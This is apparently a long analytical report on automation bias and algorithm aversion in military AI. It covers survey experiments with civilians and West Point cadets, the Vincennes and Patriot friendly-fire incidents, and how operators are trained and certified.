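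Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to aversion. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias, but its clause on training does not mention aversion. Kahn and colleagues give two reasons for this emphasis. Today's AI errors tend to look plausible, which makes them easy to accept, and people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If a staff rejects a correct proposal to strike a rocket launcher and the launcher kills soldiers the next day, few people will trace the deaths to the rejection.

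### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners follow it too readily, and people with a strong background know when to check it. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

They tested the theory on about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China covered only urban adults. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not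 see all of the aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst on their team, and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming such systems. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. On familiarity alone (roughly how much someone had heard or read about AI), the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22. The chance peaked near the average combined score, so the people most inclined to follow the machine were fairly typical members of the public.

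The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A beginner who sensibly dropped a bad guess counts the same as one who gave up a correct answer. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice more often, but reading it as automation bias requires assuming that the extra following was excessive. The estimate for the best-informed people is also uncertain. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions completely right, so few can have been near the top of the scale.

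Participants changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when told it was still being tested. They followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were described as well tested, but the AI more often when both were described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-finished algorithm to a half-trained person. Participants also changed their answers more on harder rounds, and less if they had done well during practice.

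The curve implies that a short introductory course might leave military staff near its top. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. People who have read a little about AI may differ from those who have read nothing in ways that a course wouldn't change.

### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small course bonus. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

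Participants identified each aircraft by comparing its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape with a guide. In each round, they then faced one of nine conditions. Eight combined the type of adviser (AI or human), the adviser's testing (extensive or still under way) and the advice given (right or wrong). In the ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

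The main comparison includes only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. The last row comes from a separate statistical model.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
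| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all trials with AI advice. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and it was right in roughly half of these trials, so 3.9 per cent understates how often cadets followed the AI when it was wrong. The last row uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice, from both groups, that the researchers could include in their model. It adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. On either measure, civilians followed wrong advice a little more than twice as often as cadets.

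The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if that person switches to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer therefore appears to count as having rejected right advice. The analysis almost certainly included rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there were about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed.

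Many of the 229 rejections probably came from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. If half of the 516 trials carried right advice, counting all 229 as true rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, and that aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups, is therefore much less secure than the finding about wrong advice.

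Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. Across AI and human advisers, they switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' response looks like calibrated trust, which would be a good habit in a headquarters, but the advice in the experiment was equally likely to be right under either description. They responded sensibly to what they had read, and a false claim of testing would presumably have misled them just as well.

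The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to act when the adviser gave no advice. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst using a targeting program will often see the machine's label before she has formed a judgement to compare it with, so she may well follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

### Whether training explains the difference

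Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as good news about training. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their experiment had no group of untrained cadets, so it compared cadets with civilians, who differed from them in many other ways. West Point selects its students, and all the cadets were American, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians.

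The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing between two answers would give. If the civilians were guessing, they had good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice after adjusting for the other differences, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation, but five practice rounds measure it only roughly.

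The biggest difficulty for the training explanation is that AI background did not predict these errors either. Cadets knew far more about AI than the civilians, with about 14 per cent answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full nine-country sample. If that knowledge protected them, better-informed participants should have followed wrong advice less often than others in the same group, but the researchers detected no such pattern. The effect may have been too small to show up in 870 trials. The statistical model also seems to have tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. Still, something about West Point other than knowledge of AI may explain the gap, such as practice in careful identification or a habit of sticking to a decision.

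The comparison is harder still because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person would still be a beginner. But a beginner in 2025 had probably seen an AI confidently give a wrong answer, and may have become warier. Without a new civilian sample, we cannot tell how much of the gap between the groups would remain if both had been tested in 2025.

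Cadets are also not serving officers. They answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, under no threat and with no lives at stake. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A better study would assign half of a year's cadets at random to a course on how machines fail, test everyone on the same aircraft, and repeat the test a year or two after they had joined their units.

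### Correct data, disregarded

People have died because a crew disregarded correct information from a machine, although automation bias gets most of the attention. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

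The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of that. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. He thought the ship's sensors had given the crew no clear sign that ruled out a fighter.

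The mistake began when a person attributed a machine reading to the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's identification supervisor queried the airliner's transponder and briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and he had left it set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so investigators thought the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never recorded a military code for the airliner, only one in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use.

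Word spread through the control room that the contact was an F-14. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Moments before Rogers fired, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was in fact climbing steadily and had reached about 13,000 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking the console in front of him, which had the correct altitude. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large display that could not show altitude, and he was mostly focused on the gunboats. He had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes when he fired.

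The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's system. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was heading for the ship from a military airfield and not answering warnings, and an attacker could also have been flying at its actual altitude. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every figure correctly could still have shot the airliner down.

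Navy medical experts suggested that what went wrong on the Vincennes was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The inquiry also considered a simpler mistake, that the petty officer had confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. Algorithm aversion is not a very good name for what happened, because nobody on the ship seems to have looked at the altitude, weighed it and decided that Aegis was unreliable.

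*The Fog of War*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, offers a different explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given its old one, 4474, to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The US Department of Defense inquiry did not adopt this explanation, but it is consistent with the inquiry's timeline, which shows an operator calling up track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 110 miles away and moving at 448 knots. In this version, the crew did rely on Aegis, but a poor numbering system led them to read data for the wrong aircraft.

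Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Her captain, David Carlson, watched the contact climb and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. Carlson trusted Aegis too much, while the Vincennes crew were ignoring its correct readings.

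More of the usual training might not have prevented this. The crew had trained with Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, but had never been in a real battle. Crowe recommended changing the equipment so that the large display could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Training crews to trust their system more would have done little for Aegis officers who weren't looking at its figures, and it could have made things worse for the Patriot missile crews of 2003, whose system misidentified friendly aircraft.

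### Why a better tool can produce more errors

An accurate tool may make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, probably because people who almost never see a mistake stop looking for one. A staff's ability to catch errors therefore may not stay the same when it gets a better tool.

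The number of wrong targets a staff approves in a day equals the number of targets the tool proposes, multiplied by the share that are wrong and the share of those wrong targets that the staff accepts. The two tools below are invented.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of proposals that are right | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong proposals per day | 10 | 10 |
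| Share of wrong proposals that users accept | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong approvals per day | 6 | 9 |

The newer tool is wrong a tenth as often but proposes ten times as many targets, so the staff face ten wrong proposals a day with either one. Wrong approvals rise from six to nine entirely because the staff have become less likely to catch an error. Even so, if the staff approve every correct proposal, the share of approved strikes that are mistaken falls from about 6 per cent with the older tool to 0.9 per cent with the newer one.

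Whether the newer tool is an improvement depends on what the commander would have done without it. If she would have attacked 1,000 targets a day anyway, the older tool would have led to 60 wrong approvals a day, assuming her staff still caught four errors in ten. The newer tool reduces that to nine. If she attacks 1,000 targets only because the newer tool can find them, she makes three more mistakes a day than before and has to justify them by what the additional strikes achieve. If her staff kept accepting proposals at their new rate, the newer tool would lead to as many mistakes a day as before at about 667 proposals a day.

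Tempo also affects how often people accept a machine's proposals. One officer working a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each of 100 proposals, but 36 seconds for each of 1,000. Ten officers sharing the 1,000 would have six minutes per proposal, so the time available depends on staffing as well as software. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran to give commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Staff could have used the time saved to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. Central Command's claim of more than 1,000 targets in the first day suggests that much of the time went into attacking more, but it doesn't show how many proposals were wrong or how many of those the staff caught.

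The example assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate, but they may come in groups. If a program starts mistaking water tankers for fuel lorries, it could propose thirty tankers as targets in an afternoon. An officer who has accepted the first has little reason to question the second, and she could not foresee such a group of errors from an average of nine wrong approvals a day.

Some of what looks like automation bias may also be obedience. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds for each target were probably wrong, and that the Israeli military's use of the program reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If procedure requires an officer to approve every target above a certain score, she can approve a wrong one without misjudging the machine. Teaching her to be more sceptical will not help unless her orders allow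 her to act on her doubts.

The rate at which staff accept errors is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because most accepted errors go unnoticed. A headquarters could estimate it during exercises by putting proposals in the queue that it knows are wrong and counting how many its officers approve.

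## Competence: teaching officers and crews to supervise automated weapons

Competence to supervise an automated weapon means being able to notice its mistakes during a real attack, know which control will stop them and use that control in time. "AI training" can refer to at least three kinds of knowledge that contribute to this competence.

General AI literacy means understanding how AI software works and fails, for example that a program trained on pictures of deserts may do badly in towns. System skill means knowing one weapon, including its modes, its displays and what each switch does in each mode. Tactical expertise means knowing the fighting, including how enemy missiles fly, which routes friendly aircraft take home and what the first minute of an attack usually looks like.

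Suppose a screen labels an approaching object as a ballistic missile. An operator with AI literacy knows that any label on the screen might be wrong, but not which one to check. System skill lets her call up the data behind the label and hold fire while she looks. She needs tactical expertise to suspect this particular label, perhaps because the object is coming from a direction where the enemy has no launchers.

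AI literacy is the easiest of these to teach to large numbers of people, since everyone can be given the same lectures. It may also be the least useful when someone has to make a decision. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI did not predict which participants followed wrong advice.

### A weapon with two modes

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), American crews took the Patriot air-defence system to war in 2003 with too little tactical expertise and skill with the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to find out what had gone wrong.

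Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles to intercept the hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to engage, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable for the first salvo of a nuclear war, when people would accept very high risks. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

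Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. Once a crew had switched it on, they also had few ways to influence the computer's choices. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it in automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

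The Army gave up this caution during the 1991 Gulf War. It had upgraded Patriot from 1988 to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles require this much automation, but he argues that the Army came home overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode without question.

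There were reasons for doubt at the time. Crews told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, and critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the failure to a timing error in the software, which made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

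In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, but it wasn't published until 2005. Meanwhile, the Army staffed its crews with less experienced people and gave them less training. But the crews are there to step in when the machine is wrong, which takes more skill than the old manual work did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot as an example of an organisation building automation bias into its own practices.

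### How an order to get ready fired a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to the British inquiry, which Ding cites, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but killed nobody.

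Commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again, but they also wanted to keep automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Their solution was to leave the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the Tornado incident, this arrangement led to the death of a US Navy pilot. Hawley describes the sequence:

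1. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. He meant only that they should prepare to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that implied.
4. The first available launcher to become ready fired at the track without any further order.
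5. There was no missile to hit. As the interceptor neared the expected position, it switched to its own seeker, which picked up a Navy F-18 that happened to be there.

In automatic mode, Patriot fired when it had classified a track as a threat and a launcher was ready, unless someone intervened. The false track met the first condition, and the standby setting blocked the second. Commanders had therefore turned the control for preparing a launcher into the trigger, although its name and the usual wording of the order stayed the same. A tactical director with good system skill would have realised that an order to make a launcher ready would now fire it, which a lecture on how algorithms fail would not have taught him.

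An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement, because it concluded that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley considers a reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias, but he does not report whether the Army issued one. In his view, the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged them to believe the system. He also doubts that the crew who fired on the F-18 ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

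The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded immediately by withdrawing the crews' authority to decide when to fire, even in self-defence. It could rarely have approved a shot at a ballistic missile in time, so this made Patriot nearly useless against the threat for which crews had most needed automatic mode. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

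### What training would have to do

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. When something does go wrong, they have to work out what has been happening before they can choose what to do, and this may take up much of the minute.

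American air-defence units already had to keep Patriot under "positive human control", a standard that nobody had clearly defined. Hawley found that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the system, because officials could claim to meet it by having someone sit at the control station. He argues that a supervised weapon is fully automated in practice if its crew cannot judge when to intervene.

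He sets three requirements for using such weapons prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn by experience when to trust it. They need to practise on hard cases and spend enough time at the controls to understand how the computer reaches its decisions. The military must change how it develops systems so that designers can revise them in response to what users find.

Before 2003 the Army had trained Patriot crews mainly to pass the tests for joining a unit's operating rota. Its own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A drill teaches a crew to respond correctly to a familiar signal, so if the signal is false, a well-drilled crew may make the mistake faster. Hawley describes both such crews and the software as brittle.

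After the 2003 shootings, the Army accepted that the Patriot system was not always right, added more oversight to launch decisions, and put similar incidents into its training. It taught trainees to question the computer's classification of a track. But in 2017 Hawley reported that neither schools nor units had lengthened their training substantially. Most of the new material was added to older courses, and the Army still moved people out of the control station before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept happening in tests of Patriot software, especially when exercises departed from their script.

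These findings suggest that keeping the same people in the job for longer would help crews more than another training module on automation bias. Longer postings would be expensive and would conflict with how the Army manages careers. Hawley compares Patriot units unfavourably with nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier flight decks, where crews do dangerous work reliably by staying alert to small signs of trouble. He notes that some of these communities had to develop their own cultures, often at odds with the services they belonged to.

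Training operators to doubt the system can also go too far. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, an operator who insists on checking each one will be overwhelmed, and Hawley counts this as a failure too. A competent crew has to let the computer act on its own in that attack, but not when a single odd track appears on a quiet night. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which people most need to step in.

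Hawley's account is personal, and the Army had ignored his warnings. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003, but Hawley claims only that he can predict the kinds of error, not how many there will be or when. He does not compare crews with long and short training. He argues for better training, but after 35 years he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

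### Whether better crews would have prevented the shootings

Ding thinks training could have done little. He traces software-related accidents to how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and the people who will use the system give feedback mainly during testing at the end. By then it is too late and too costly to change the basic design, so users are left with confusing displays and known faults.

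Patriot fits this description well. In 1985, its main contractor, Raytheon, won a contract to modernise the software. The part of the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed poorly in exercises before the war. A Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the shootings was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

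His standard for strong evidence is a known fault that arose from how the software was developed and that more training could not have addressed. The Tornado case does not quite meet this standard, because the Army neither corrected the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles nor covered it in operator training, so we don't know whether a warning would have helped crews. The two fatal shootings also differ in how much a person could have done to prevent them.

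| | British Tornado | US Navy F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer got wrong | It classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | It reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Whether people knew of the fault | Yes, from operational tests | Ding considers it relatively unpredictable |
| What a better crew might have done | Questioned the label, in about a minute | Kept the launchers on standby, or left automatic mode first |
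| What better design might have done | Corrected the faults that tests had found | Required a separate command to fire |

The last two rows are guesses about events that did not happen. If they are right, Ding's explanation is stronger for the Tornado, because a crew with only a minute and unreliable identification data would have struggled to save it. Training seems more likely to have saved the F-18, because the person who gave the fatal order had lost track of which mode his batteries were in. But a designer who had watched crews use standby as a safety catch might also have seen that danger.

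Hawley and Ding disagree less than this comparison suggests. Hawley criticizes the same waterfall process in his third requirement, and he considers reforming it even harder than the technical work of fitting people and machines together. Ding relies on Hawley's evidence, including Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley's tests had shown the problem, but the Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money. Anyone who cites Patriot to argue for more training alone is therefore using only part of Hawley's case.

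Ding finds the same pattern in other systems. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built the Navy's Aegis combat system, wanted its display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in Vietnam on ships with similar, earlier equipment, and he argued with his boss about the feature until he was screaming. Aegis went to sea without it, and the crew of the USS Vincennes later reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements had included only one meeting, which lasted a few hours.

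Poor design and poor training can also make each other worse. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen steering system was confusing and its manuals were poor. Investigators found that the crew had too little training on it. The captain was used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. Experienced users often work around a bad system, which can be dangerous if they do not know what the workaround switches off.

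Ding's example of success is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, had developed its flight-planning program through repeated testing with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers introduced several fixes within 12 hours, with users telling them what they needed. This is encouraging, but it was one operation, and the software planned flights rather than controlling weapons. Ding's evidence consists of three accidents and one success, all American. It cannot show how often systems built by the waterfall method work safely, or how much danger remains when users have a say from the start.

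In December 2024, twenty-one years after the Patriot shootings, a US Navy ship made a similar mistake. It shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after taking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed, so the case does not clarify whether training or equipment is to blame for such mistakes.

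The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 adds little evidence so far. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and that all six crew members had survived. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) favoured a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot as the explanation and treated the case as a warning about automated weapons.

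Other reports suggest that a pilot shot the aircraft down. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. No official finding appears to have become public by early October. If a pilot did fire, Patriot's software had no part in the shootdown, and the case is mainly about how people identify aircraft in a crowded sky.

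### What officers learn about AI

Much of the current discussion of officer education is about AI literacy. In *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), a journal issue from West Point's Modern War Institute, Adam Ropelewski urges the US Army to prioritize training, leader development and AI literacy. He worries that officers who rely too heavily on algorithmic recommendations will show less initiative. The Army depends on that initiative because it expects junior leaders to act on their commander's intent when orders are late or incomplete.

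Ropelewski, like the Army planning document he quotes, also expects AI to reduce the mental burden on commanders and their staffs. This may be true of gathering and sorting information, but Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that supervision is different. Patriot operators had less to do from moment to moment, but they had more indicators to watch and a more complicated system to understand. An army that expects software to make the work easier may conclude that it can train people less, as the U.S. Army did after 1991.

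Some staff do practice with particular systems. By March 2025, even Army contracting staff had used a simulation of the Maven Smart System in a large exercise. Such practice builds skill with the system, but it doesn't necessarily give staff the tactical expertise to see that a proposed target makes no sense. The War College class that Lushenko described reached a similar view about AI-written plans.

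*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes a semester-long military ethics course at Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest, in which officer cadets practised judgement using Major Plato, a simulation built on a large language model. Each cadet commands a mission and makes a decision that has no single correct answer, and the model responds with consequences or counter-arguments. Simulated staff members, each with a personality, sometimes help the cadet and sometimes only appear to.

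Many cadets learned to tailor their answers to the software. They quickly settled on stock phrases such as "proportionality" and "necessity", even when these fitted the situation badly. Their justifications echoed their instructions, and they kept making "safe" decisions that a real commander would probably not have made. Some sent machines instead of soldiers even where this increased the danger to civilians. Their reasoning proved weak when instructors questioned them afterwards.

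This resembles the problem with Patriot's rote drills. If students can see what earns approval, they will practise earning it, and a high score will be poor evidence of judgement. The study's remedy is for instructors to assess the reasons cadets give in person, not how far their choices agree with the AI. This rule would also suit a course on targeting software, where an officer who always agrees with a good tool can get excellent marks without ever checking it.

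Some cadets developed better arguments over the semester, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The evidence for this is slight because it comes from records of play, the cadets' explanations and instructors' notes, with no comparison group, and the analysis relied partly on AI-derived conclusions. It is stronger evidence of how students can game a simulator than of a simulator improving their judgement.

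### Training people as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes centring training on skill with the system. He argues that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of an AI system, much as a dog handler works with one dog. A handler can't know what the dog is thinking, but she doesn't need to, because she has spent enough time with it to sense when it is about to misbehave. She also decides when to take it off the leash.

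Nathan Wood argues that familiarity with a system can matter more than its transparency. The explanations that many engineers hope will make opaque systems safer can themselves be wrong, so users must decide whether to trust them too. A pet's owner may be better at noticing that something is wrong with it than an animal psychologist who knows far more about its species. Training also shapes behaviour. A hunting Labrador and a guide dog will both fetch an object, but the hunting dog will charge over obstacles while the guide dog puts its owner's safety first. A handler who has watched the training will know which behaviour to expect.

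Applied to weapons, the idea would mean starting training earlier. Soldiers usually first see a system once it is finished, but Wood wants future handlers to be present while engineers train the AI, to learn what data it uses, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler could refuse to release the system if she judged the danger to civilians too great, even if an officer had ordered its use. After a mission, she would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

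This would meet some of Hawley's and Ding's objections. Handlers would build trust from experience, including of failure, as Hawley recommends. Their attempts to break the system would also give engineers the early user criticism that Ding finds missing from the waterfall process. A Patriot handler who had spent months trying to fool the computer might well have discovered that it mistook aircraft for missiles, but this would have helped only if the contractor had then been willing to change the software.

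The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, and an enemy may have caused it by corrupting the training data. Handlers can also become too attached. Wood cites a soldier in a bomb-disposal unit who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending one. He suggests transferring the AI program between replaceable machines, so that a handler could keep the same partner after losing a vehicle.

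The method also has practical difficulties. A company may train one model and sell it to an army for use on thousands of drones, and only a few of the eventual handlers could watch the training. An update can change the software's behaviour overnight and leave the handler's instincts out of date. Armies that move operators to new posts before they become proficient, as Hawley found with Patriot, would also break up the partnerships the method depends on.

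Familiarity helps only when the handler finds out about mistakes. A dog handler sees immediately when the dog bites the wrong person, while an officer who approves targets from a distant headquarters may never learn that a building held no rockets. Long use without visible errors could make her more confident without making her better at judging the system, which is how the Army came to trust Patriot after 1991. The handler model therefore suits a small team with a drone or a ground robot better than a staff working through Maven's lists. Wood offers it as a sketch and argues by analogy, without an experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators. A trial could have some crews help train the system while others take the standard course, then test both groups on faults that neither had seen.

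## Accreditation: how systems, operators and units are certified

Accreditation is a formal finding by an authority that a system, person or unit is fit for a stated use. A brigade commander who wants to strike a warehouse has not tested the software that labelled it, and she has probably never met the analyst who measured its position. Accreditation lets her rely on the people who checked the software and the analyst, as long as she knows what they checked.

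A system's certificate covers one version of the system, doing a stated job in conditions like those of the tests, but not the people who will use it. A person's certificate shows that she could do a task to a set standard in front of an examiner, on the equipment used that day. Accrediting an organisation, such as a targeting cell or a training school, means inspecting how it works, including whether its staff hold the right certificates and whether it investigates its mistakes. An accredited cell may still have nobody qualified on duty at a given time.

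Certifying a weapon system and its operators separately does not certify how they work together. In 2003 the US Army had fielded Patriot and qualified its crews, but the arrangement that led to the F-18 pilot's death, with the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, was improvised during the war. Nobody seems to have tested whether crews understood it.

### Measuring coordinates

The American armed forces already certify some of the people who help to aim weapons, including those who do target coordinate mensuration, the precise measurement of a point's latitude, longitude and height from imagery. A satellite-guided bomb flies to whatever position the aircrew enters, so a forty-metre error in measurement can make it hit the house next door.

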